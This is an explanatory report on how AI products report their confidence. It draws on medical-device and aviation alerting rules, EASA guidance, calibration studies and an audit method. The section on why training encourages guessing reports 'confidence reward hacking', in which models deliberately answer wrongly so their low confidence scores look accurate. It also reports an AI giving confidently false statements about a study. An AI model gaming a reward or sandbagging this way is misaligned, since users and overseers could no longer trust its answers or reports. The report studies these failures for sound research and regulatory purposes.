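The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has a much shorter rule, which requires manufacturers of diagnostic and measuring devices to indicate "the limits of accuracy". The 1993 directive that the regulation replaced already required this for measuring devices.

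Suppose a thermometer's manual lists its accuracy as plus or minus 0.1°C. If the thermometer shows 38.2°C, the patient's temperature should lie between 38.1°C and 38.3°C. The manual describes the device as a whole, but the user can also rely on it to judge how far to trust a single reading, because the margin of error is about the same every time.

AI software often lacks this regularity. For example, a program that measures how well a heart pumps from an ultrasound scan might be accurate to within 5 percentage points on clear scans but only 15 on blurred ones. Doctors will doubt good measurements if the manual gives the limit as 15, and trust bad ones if it gives 5. The manual could give both figures, but doctors would then have to judge which kind of scan they have, and the software may be better at that. The same test can help with Article 13, since documentation is a reasonable substitute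 for a confidence display when errors are similar from case to case, but a poor one when they vary a lot.

The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where certain older product-safety laws already protect people equally well. If it did so for medical devices, the device rules on "limits of accuracy" might matter more to manufacturers than Article 15 of the Act.

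### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer buys software that scores each job application out of 100 and ranks the applicants. Two hundred people apply, and the recruiter plans to interview the top 20. Software for this purpose is high-risk under Annex III. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

Once the duties apply, the employer will receive instructions that describe the tool in general, including its purpose, its accuracy in tests and what could make it less accurate. They might state, for example, that 16 of the tool's top 20 candidates were also among the 20 that experienced recruiters chose, and that it does worse on applications from people who have changed careers. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, when appropriate, the tool's performance for particular groups.

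The recruiter sees a ranked list in which the applicant in 20th place has 71.2 points and the one in 21st has 71.0. The points estimate how well each person suits the job. They don't measure the system's confidence in those estimates, though a recruiter could easily mistake "71" for a 71% chance of something.

Now suppose that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. Judging by the scores alone, the chance that the person in 20th place is really the better match is

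$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{71.2-71.0}{\sqrt{3^2+3^2}}\right)=\Phi(0.047)\approx 0.52$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. So the software is about 52% confident in the order of these two people, and one of them gets an interview on what is almost a coin toss. A recruiter who knew this might interview a few more people or read the applications near the cut-off again.

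The vendor could convey this without a confidence display. If the error is the same for everyone, the manual can advise recruiters to ignore differences of a few points, which would arguably satisfy Article 13. But if the error is 3 points for people with conventional careers and 10 for career changers, that advice is hard to apply, and a margin beside each score would be much more useful.

The vendor would have to test those margins, which is difficult in hiring because employers never learn how rejected applicants would have done in the job. A vendor can compare the tool's output with human recruiters' decisions instead, but the tool will then look accurate even when it repeats their mistakes.

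The applicant in 21st place learns less than the recruiter. Under Article 26, the employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Before using such a system on existing staff, it must also inform the affected workers and their representatives. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. As CERRE points out, that explanation covers the AI's role in the decision rather than its output. The employer could say that the software ranked the applications and that a recruiter interviewed the top 20, without mentioning how close the result was.

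A counterfactual of the kind AESIA recommends would give the applicant more information, for example that one more year of experience would have earned an interview. That could correctly describe how the software works and still mislead the applicant, because with a gap of 0.2 points and an error of 3, chance may have decided the ranking.

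## How aviation rules make machines report their reliability

An airliner's satellite-navigation receiver continually calculates a limit on its own error and must warn the crew when that limit is too wide for what the aircraft is doing. This requirement is probably the closest thing in force to a mandatory confidence score. Most other cockpit alerts show how quickly the crew must respond, but not how likely the alert is to be right. European regulators are now writing rules for AI in aviation that draw on both approaches.

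### Cockpit alerts and urgency

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. Its rule on alerts in large aircraft, printed in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sorts them into three levels:

| Level | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice immediately and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
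| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond afterwards | Any except red or green |

Each alert must give the crew enough information to identify the problem and decide what to do, if anything. Warnings and cautions must reach at least two senses, for instance with a light and a sound. Designers must also limit other uses of red, amber and yellow in the cockpit so that the colours keep their meaning.

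The ranking does not depend on how likely an alert is to be true. Suppose a real engine fire sets off the alarm once in a million flights, and a faulty detector sets it off twice in a million. Only a third of the alarms would be real, but every one would have to be a red warning, because a crew that waits to find out could lose the aircraft. A minor fault detected with near certainty gets only an advisory. If the colours showed confidence instead, the minor fault would get a stronger alert than the possible fire, even though the fire needs a faster response.

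The rule deals with probability at the design stage. Manufacturers must minimise the effects of false alerts, which come from a failure in the alerting system, and of nuisance alerts, which come from a system that works as designed but goes off at the wrong moment. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the agency's advice on how to comply, has a section on both. When it proposed the current rule, the FAA wrote that events the crew does not need to know about should not trigger an alert. The manufacturer should therefore have filtered out most doubtful alerts before they could reach the pilots.

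NLR's *New cockpit warning and alert systems*, a page from the Dutch aerospace research centre, lists risks of software that checks whether an aircraft is keeping to its planned path. If the software raises too many false alerts, the crew may ignore a true one. If the crew relies on it too heavily, they may miss a deviation when no alert appears. Similarly, users may ignore a "low confidence" label if an AI product puts it on a third of its answers, and they may miss errors in unlabelled answers if the product hardly ever uses it.

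Some of the rule's smaller provisions would suit AI products. A crew must be able to silence an alert that malfunctions and distracts them, but the control must not be so easy to reach that they press it by reflex. The cockpit must then show clearly that the alert is off. Similarly, a chatbot that let users hide its confidence scores could keep a small notice on the screen that they are hidden. Alerts must also remain understandable when several arrive together, and the US Department of Transportation (2013) notes that a manufacturer may have to demonstrate likely combinations. Software that colours each sentence of a long answer by confidence would need a similar test.

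The rule's history is a reason not to fix one form of display in law. The first version took effect in 1977 and prescribed separate coloured lights. The FAA did not amend it until 2010, by which time cockpits combined lights, sounds, vibrations and messages. Even specialists with decades of experience can disagree about the details of how an instrument should indicate failure. European regulators adopted a matching rule in June 2011, but the FAA records that it and its European, Canadian and Brazilian counterparts have disagreed about failure flags, which mark readings on the main flight display as unreliable.

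### How a receiver limits its own error

A navigation receiver estimates the aircraft's position from several satellites' signals. The estimate is always slightly wrong, and a pilot descending through cloud cannot see by how much. Aviation standards therefore require "integrity", meaning the system must warn the crew in time when its position estimate is not good enough for the current manoeuvre.

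Consider an approach in which satellite guidance takes the aircraft down to 200 feet, or 61 metres, above the runway before the pilot has to see it. The receiver gets help from a network of ground stations, such as WAAS in the United States or EGNOS in Europe. The calculation for height goes as follows:

1. The ground stations know their own positions exactly, so they can measure the errors in each satellite's signal. The network broadcasts corrections, along with an estimate of how much error might remain.
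2. The receiver combines these estimates with the satellites' positions in the sky, since satellites bunched together give a less certain fix. The result is a standard deviation for the aircraft's height, written $\sigma_V$.
3. The receiver multiplies the standard deviation by 5.33, the figure in the industry's technical standard. This gives the vertical protection level, a bound on the height error. If errors follow a normal distribution, only about one in ten million falls outside it.
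4. The receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error that the manoeuvre can tolerate.
5. If the protection level is larger, the receiver must alert the crew that it can no longer support the approach.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, allows a vertical alert limit of 35 metres for this kind of approach. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 metres. Then

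$$\text{protection level} = 5.33 \times 4 \approx 21.3 \text{ metres}$$

This is below 35 metres, so the approach can continue. If the receiver then loses a satellite and the standard deviation rises to 7 metres, the protection level becomes 37.3 metres and the crew must get an alert. They can climb away or switch to a procedure that does not need precise height from the satellites.

The alert means that the receiver can no longer guarantee the position, though the true error may have been 2 metres the whole time. Pilots learn in training that an alert doesn't necessarily mean the position is wrong. A correct answer from an AI product can likewise have a low confidence score, and users who see this once or twice may conclude that the scores are useless.

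ICAO also limits how long a warning can take. For this approach it must reach the crew within six seconds of the system going out of tolerance. An aircraft flying at 140 knots on a three-degree slope covers about 430 metres in that time and descends about 23, so a much slower warning could come too late. The limits are looser where an error does less harm:

| Phase of flight | Largest tolerable error | Time to warn the crew |
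|---|---|---|
| En route over land | 3.7 km horizontally | 5 minutes |
| Near an airport | 1.85 km horizontally | 15 seconds |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m horizontally | 10 seconds |
| Approach down to 200 feet | 40 m horizontally, 35 m vertically | 6 seconds |

A receiver with a horizontal protection level of 300 metres is therefore good enough for the third row but not for the fourth. In the same way, an 85% confidence displayed by an AI product may be plenty for suggesting a recipe but far too low for changing the dose of a heart drug.

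The receiver's bound also differs from an ordinary confidence score because its probability is fixed and its size varies. A chatbot that reports a confidence score makes one definite claim and varies the probability attached to it. A prediction set is closer to the receiver's method because it lists more possible answers when the software is less certain.

Nobody could verify a one-in-ten-million bound just by counting failures, because an evaluator would need about 30 million approaches without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. Engineers rely instead on models of how satellites, signals and the atmosphere behave, and on ground stations that continuously compare the signals with known positions. A chatbot's developer has no comparable theory of when the model will be wrong about a dose. But the developer claims far less, and an evaluator can check a claim of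 85% with a manageable number of answers.

The navigation bound is also deliberately pessimistic. Errors are usually a metre or two, while the bound may be 20 metres, because designers add safety margins at each step. Someone who judged the receiver by calibration alone would call it badly underconfident. An AI regulator would have to choose between calibration and caution, since a strict limit on calibration error would penalise a medical product for overstating its uncertainty to be safe.

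### Accuracy reports for other machines

A separate US rule, 14 CFR 91.227, requires aircraft to broadcast how reliable their reported position is. It applies to the equipment that aircraft have needed since 2020 to fly in most busy US airspace. Along with its position, an aircraft transmits codes for accuracy and integrity. The accuracy code must correspond to an error below 0.05 nautical miles, about 93 metres, at least 95% of the time. The integrity code gives a wider radius, which must be below 0.2 nautical miles, or 370 metres. A third code puts the chance of the aircraft being outside that radius without warning at no more than one in ten million. The aircraft must broadcast any change in the integrity radius within 12 seconds.

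These codes go mainly to computers on the ground or in other aircraft, which can apply the same threshold every time and ignore a position that is too uncertain for the task. The computers will not misread a code the way some chatbot users misread a confidence figure such as "85%".

A mandate for AI could use this idea without showing anyone a number. Hospital software could pass on a confidence score with each scan, and the hospital's system could send the doubtful ones to a second radiologist. A hiring tool could present applicants just above and just below the cut-off to the recruiter as tied. Someone would still have to choose the thresholds, and a poor choice would affect every case, not just those handled by one careless user. But requiring products to supply the score in machine-readable form would be useful even if displaying it helped people very little.

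### The missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of its nose that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the cockpit is supposed to display the message "AOA DISAGREE". From this message, the crew can tell that at least one reading is wrong, but not which one, so it serves as a simple confidence display.

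Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every MAX, but the display software enabled it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. In its September 2020 final report, the US House transportation committee found that the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, soon after deliveries began, and planned to fix it in a 2020 software update. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people.

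On that flight the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. An automatic system called MCAS used only the left one and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had the same fault the day before, when another crew landed it safely. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors, mostly because of its effect on maintenance. Because the message never appeared, the earlier crew could not report it, and the engineers lacked a clue that would have pointed them to the sensor.

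Boeing said the alert was not necessary for safe flight, and the message alone might not have saved Flight 610. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so a crew that saw "AOA DISAGREE" would not have learned from it why the nose kept dropping.

A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and regulators grounded the fleet. In November 2020 the FAA ordered changes that airlines had to make before the aircraft could carry passengers again. The order required software that makes the alert work on every MAX, a checklist for crews to follow when it appears, and new flight-control software that compares the sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The last change probably matters most for safety, because the aircraft now responds to the disagreement automatically instead of leaving everything to the pilots.

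An alert that doesn't work looks the same as one that hasn't been triggered. The crews saw no disagreement message and had no way to tell that the aircraft could not show one. AI products could fail in the same way if a software update disabled the low-confidence mark, or if a company sold it only with the premium version. An inspector would therefore have to test the product that customers use, for example by giving it a badly blurred scan and checking that the mark appears. Reading the design documents would not have caught Boeing's mistake, since the design included the alert.

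The AI counterpart to comparing two sensors is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This check is weaker because the repeated answers come from the same model and can all contain the same error, whereas an aircraft's sensors are separate devices, so a bent vane on one side does not affect the other.

### Europe's plans for AI in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the FDA in calling for AI systems to estimate their own confidence. Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* (EASA, March 2024) covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It is guidance and not yet a rule, but EASA was already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a single design.

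EASA expects the applicant, usually the manufacturer, to meet a series of numbered objectives. Those that concern confidence fit together like this:

| Objective | What the applicant should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | A system that can indicate its level of confidence in an output |
| EXP-05 | A check that the inputs are within the conditions the system was designed for |
| EXP-06 | A check that the outputs are within the specified performance limits |
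| EXP-07 | A check that confidence stays within a specified operational level |
| EXP-08 | A record of what these checks found |
| EXP-18 | Training and procedures for users when a check raises a problem |
| EXP-19 | Timely information about unsafe operating conditions, so that users can correct them |

For instance, a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft might be trained on daylight images and have a minimum confidence of 95%. On a snowy evening, one check could report that the light is outside the intended conditions, and another that confidence has dropped to 80%. The crew would then respond as they were trained to, such as by continuing on other instruments or abandoning the landing.

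The system needs the input check as well as the confidence score, because a model can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, says that input data must match the expected distribution before performance on new data can be guaranteed. The 85% beside a drug dose has no such safeguard unless the developer has defined which patients and drugs it applies to.

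These provisions don't require that pilots see a percentage. EXP-04 and EXP-07 are in a part of the paper written mainly for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, where EASA says the system should compute a confidence level and include it in its explanations "as needed". The objectives for users are to provide procedures and information about unsafe conditions. EXP-19, which a manufacturer could satisfy with an amber light, closely resembles an older duty, described by the US Department of Transportation, to warn crews of unsafe system operating conditions so that they can take corrective action.

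EASA also expects the amount of explanation to depend on the situation. A pilot with time might ask for details, while one in an emergency needs something concise, and in some time-critical cases EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation. The FDA used the same lack of time as a reason to keep urgent medical software under its review. EASA can accept less explanation for the pilot because it, too, examines the system before anyone flies with it.

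The objectives do less to ensure that the displayed confidence is accurate. EXP-04 calls for an indication based on measurements or a quantified level of uncertainty, but it sets no minimum for calibration or discrimination. Product B from the earlier example, which marked every answer 75%, could arguably satisfy that wording. EASA does mention calibration in a passage on surrogate models, which are fast substitutes for slower simulations, but it circularly defines a calibrated model as one that "produces calibrated probabilities". In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) similarly complains that EASA's rules for operating conditions state what developers must achieve, but that EASA has issued no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for doing it.

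### From guidance to binding rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems. The Act's articles on transparency and oversight would thus apply to aviation through aviation's own rules.

The proposal keeps much of the concept paper's structure. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says the proposal covers explainability, human oversight, "uncertainty in outcomes" and behaviour on data from outside the intended conditions. Organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. EASA does not mention a confidence score for each output, either in that article or in its own short summary of the proposal. Anyone citing aviation as a precedent for mandatory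 scores should therefore check whether EXP-04 remains in the final specifications.

EASA also proposes that safety-related systems should not learn while in service. Developers would train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled change. This would make confidence much easier to regulate, because the model in service would be the same one that was tested. Its confidence scores could still become less accurate if operating conditions changed. Chatbot providers often replace their models, and each replacement could make earlier calibration tests obsolete.

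The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that systems whose workings nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and warned that an AI system at the edge of its operating conditions might make up a solution without alerting the user. Pilots have an interest in rules that keep them in charge, but this warning is a good argument for checking inputs and confidence automatically, because a crew under pressure cannot be expected to spot a convincing but made-up solution.

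None of this is binding yet. Comments on the proposal closed on 10 March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. It was due in 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025), but had not appeared when Ryan's article was published.

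In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 3, which extends the concept paper to advanced automation whose human user may be far away or absent. If nobody is there to read a display, the machine itself has to act when its confidence is low. Some developers are still designing for a crew. Ryan describes a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps pilots compare options and identify uncertainty but leaves the decision to them.

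### Products without pilots, sensors or limits

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that tools may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This resembles the FDA's exemption for software when a doctor can review the basis for its output, but is stricter because someone must actually do the checking. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic.

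For the woman with eleven drugs, the answer is probably no. A pilot who sees a low-confidence alert has trained for it and has a checklist. If her chatbot shows 60%, she has to work out whether to take the old dose, the new one or neither. The nearest substitute for a checklist is an on-screen instruction such as "Do not change the dose until you have asked a pharmacist". This may help her more than the number does, though she can ignore it, whereas an airline pilot has to follow procedure.

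Alert limits are harder to transfer, because somebody has to decide how large an error is tolerable. Aviation authorities can do this for a runway approach, which is the same task thousands of times a day. People ask a general-purpose chatbot about so many things that no regulator could set a limit for each, but narrower products often have a specific enough task. The heart-scan software described earlier, for example, has an error of 5 points on clear scans and 15 on blurred ones. If cardiologists agreed that an error above 10 points could change the treatment, the software could show its measurement for clear scans and request a new scan for blurred ones, so the doctor would not have to interpret a confidence percentage.

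The software would also need a source of correct answers, like the ground stations, to check its error estimates against. A hospital could give a sample of patients a second, more accurate test and compare the results with the confidence the software recorded at the time. This comparison depends on saved records, which is one reason to copy EASA's record-keeping objective. Hiring has no such test, so a rule modelled on aviation would suit the heart software much better than the hiring tool.

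## Testing whether a product's confidence is accurate

Without a theory of when a chatbot will be wrong, the only way to check whether a confidence score of 85% is accurate is to collect many answers marked 85% and count how many are right. How the developer produced the score partly determines what the count shows and whether the result will hold for other users.

### Where a score can come from

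Software that sorts its inputs into fixed categories, such as a program that classifies photographs of moles, already calculates a probability for each category, so displaying the highest one takes little extra work. In modern neural networks that probability is often too high, but a developer can correct it using a set of cases with known answers. One common correction divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If there are two categories and their raw scores differ by 2, the higher probability is 88%, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 73%. The correction doesn't help with a photograph that belongs to no category, such as a picture of a tattoo, because the program still has to split 100% among types of mole.

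Language models calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and a developer can average these over the answer. This also takes little computation, but it requires access to the probabilities, which commercial providers often restrict, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues point out in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). The average also depends on the answer's wording as well as its content. If a model splits its probability between "5 mg" and "half the usual dose", each looks doubtful even when they mean the same thing. When a model writes out its reasoning first, its answer tends to look too certain, because the reasoning has usually settled on that answer already. The probability is then high whether or not the reasoning was sound.

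Asking the model to state its confidence takes only a few extra words and works with any chatbot, but the number may carry little information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked for a percentage report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. The similarity between the two was below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. A developer with access to the model's internals may therefore be able to offer a much better score than the one a user gets by asking.

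Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Fifty answers cost roughly fifty times as much as one, and a model can make the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 computer science students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions, the largest of these models gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is now old, but a smaller check on newer Claude models showed the same overconfidence. Two of the three Claude models also gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4.1 more often than chance would explain, so agreement between different companies' products is not independent confirmation.

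The last option is to train a separate model to predict the first one's errors. The developer needs thousands of graded answers for training and then has to run two models instead of one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared this with several cheaper methods, using a small open model that they had trained on questions requiring facts from several paragraphs. They then tried the same scores on six unfamiliar sets of questions:

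| Source of the score | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions | Discrimination, familiar questions | Discrimination, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word probabilities | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Separate model of the same size | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Simple predictor reading the model's internal state | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
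| Stated confidence after training for calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The model answered 63% of the familiar questions correctly, so it would get a calibration error of 0.37 by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Word probabilities were nearly as badly calibrated, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method on these questions, so a developer could probably have rescaled them into a useful score. Every method was less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, including the one the researchers had designed to avoid this.

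### How close current models come

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions had no answer that a model could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 even though it was one of the newer models in the test, so a regulator can't assume an update will improve a product's calibration.

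Newer models still differ a great deal in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six companies' leading models on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90–100%, averaging 98.5%, but was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 94.5% confidence on its answers in that range and was right on 95% of them. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5's accuracy in that range fell to 89%, while its average confidence fell only to 93.5%.

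The test is small, and grading errors account for some of the measured overconfidence. Sánchez's software sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In the harder version of the test, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Provisionally correcting the grading lowered the figure to about 50%. Confident errors were still common, but their exact rate is uncertain.

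*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (November 2026) tested still newer models on a very different skill, naming the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time with an average confidence of 14.9%, and GPT-6.1 Sol was right 10.9% of the time with an average confidence of 13.9%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right only 5% of the time, with an average confidence of 43%. Matching averages prove little, as Product B's uniform 75% showed, but Opus 5.5 was also right more often when it was more confident. When it stated at least 25% confidence, it was right 76% of the time.

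The largest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from mathematics research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 suitable for the test, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, since it solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70.

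This was an unusually severe test. The model had to forecast whether it could solve a problem, rather than judge an answer it had already written. It also chose the problems itself, and anyone who picks the tasks that look easiest will tend to pick ones they have underestimated. Even so, a closely related model was overconfident by about 16 points on financial documents and by 51 points here, so a company that tests calibration on one kind of task learns little about calibration on another.

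Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests something closer to everyday use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive political topics. But some chatbots gave outdated information as if it were current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

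The benchmark's transparency criterion includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, but this is a judgment about wording, not a comparison of stated probabilities with accuracy. The benchmark does show why a calibration test needs regular maintenance. If a benefit rate changes in April, an answer marked 95% confident in March can be wrong a month later even though the software hasn't changed, and the examiner's answer key will also be wrong unless somebody updates it.

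### Why training encourages guessing

Part of the explanation is how developers grade their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure should guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A company that wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to train its model to answer every question.

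The four researchers also reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Language models are therefore not inevitably overconfident. Three of the researchers work at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming the industry's benchmarks, but their arithmetic is sound regardless.

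Their remedy is to tell the model how sure it should be before answering, and to set the penalty accordingly. If the required confidence is $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. A model with a chance $p$ of being right gains from answering only when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>t.$$

At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula yields 3. This penalty teaches a model when to decline to answer, but doesn't by itself produce a percentage that a company could show to users.

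The calibration training in the last row of the table above does produce one. Damani and colleagues had their model give an answer and a confidence $q$, and rewarded it with 1 point for a right answer minus the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome. If the chance of being right is $p$, the model does best by stating $q=p$, and its average reward is then

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so it also encourages the model to give its best answer. Accuracy on the familiar questions barely changed, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% after ordinary training.

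Without the point for a right answer, a model could score better by deliberately answering wrongly. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, honestly marked 60%, would lose 0.24 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer marked 0% would lose nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. In their experiments, models trained with badly designed rewards learned to answer some questions wrongly so that their low confidence would look accurate.

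Calibration training can also stall. If a model outputs 95% almost every time, it rarely outputs 60%, so it seldom receives the reward for doing so. Wang and colleagues found that training only shifted their model's average confidence. They propose giving the model examples with a wider range of scores before the reward training starts. Developers can therefore provide better scores than most chatbots now give, but regulators could not assume that an off-the-shelf training method will produce them.

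### Long answers and long tasks

Suppose the reply to the woman with eleven drugs contains ten claims, including the new dose, how often to take it and which side effects to watch for. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

The developer could accurately label the reply 95%, for the average claim, or 60%, for the reply as a whole. If the claims all depend on one fact, such as her kidney function, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that the whole reply is right could be close to 95%. The developer could also score only the dose, which is what she asked about. An auditor can't grade the score until the developer says which of these it means.

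Scoring each claim separately avoids the ambiguity of a single score for a whole reply. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method that trains a model to put a confidence score on every sentence. Sánchez prefers to link each claim to the passage that supports it, which he calls a receipt, so that a third party can check it. He reports a case in which Fable 5 gave him accurate tables along with three false statements about how his own study worked, all in the same confident tone. A single score for that reply would have been too low for the tables or too high for the false statements. However, a receipt takes the user more work than a percentage, and it can't be provided for a claim that has no source, such as a prediction.

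Tasks with many steps have a similar problem, because errors accumulate. An agent that carries out 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, will finish without an error about 82% of the time. In Sánchez's simpler test, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered every question that required two linked look-ups, but only 67% of those that required five. It still reported 90–100% confidence in every answer. A developer could make the scores more accurate simply by lowering them as the number of steps grows.

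### How to run an audit

An audit compares the scores that users see with the truth. Whoever carries it out would need to do the following:

1. Fix the product version, the kind of question and the definition of a right answer before starting.
2. Draw questions from real use, in the proportions in which people ask them, and keep them from the developer.
3. Record each answer and its score from the product that customers use.
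4. Have experts grade the answers without seeing the scores.
5. Count refusals and ungradable questions, and report how many there were.
6. Compare confidence with accuracy in each band, and measure discrimination and the Brier score.
7. Repeat the test for important groups of users and after software updates.

The studies of language models had most of their trouble with the fourth and fifth steps. Sánchez had to audit his own grader. Khaitan and colleagues discarded 13 of their 100 conjectures because eight had already been solved and five did not state the intended problem clearly. Refusals can also distort the result, like the rejected photographs in the FDA's skin app example. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which removes the advantage of refusing. Keeping the questions secret prevents outsiders from checking whether they were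 fair.

The number of graded answers depends on how precise the result has to be. If a band's true accuracy is $p$ and the auditor wants to measure it to within a margin $m$ at 95% confidence, the standard formula is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

For a 90% band and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 384 answers. Lower bands need more because their outcomes vary more: 683 answers at 80%, 896 at 70%, 1,024 at 60% and 1,067 at 50%. The total grows quickly:

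| What the auditor checks, to within 3 points | Graded answers |
|---|---|
| One band, at 90% | 384 |
| Five bands, from 50% to 90% | 4,054 |
| Five bands for each of four groups of users | 16,216 |
| The same, after each of three updates a year | 48,648 |

If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to grade an answer about a dose, grading the answers in the second row takes about 676 hours and those in the last row about 8,100, roughly a year's work for four people. The auditor may also have to collect far more answers than the experts grade. If only 5% of a product's answers fall in the 60% band, finding 1,024 of them means collecting about 20,000. The score is visible before grading, so the experts only have to grade those the auditor selects.

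The formula assumes the answers are independent. Asking 41 questions three times each, as Sánchez did, gives 123 answers but much less information than 123 different questions would. An auditor who makes many comparisons should also expect some false alarms. With five bands and four groups there are 20 checks, and even a perfectly calibrated product has about a 64% chance of missing the margin on at least one. Bands with few answers also make the calibration error look worse than it is. In a perfectly calibrated 90% band with only 20 answers, the measured gap will average about 5 points by chance.

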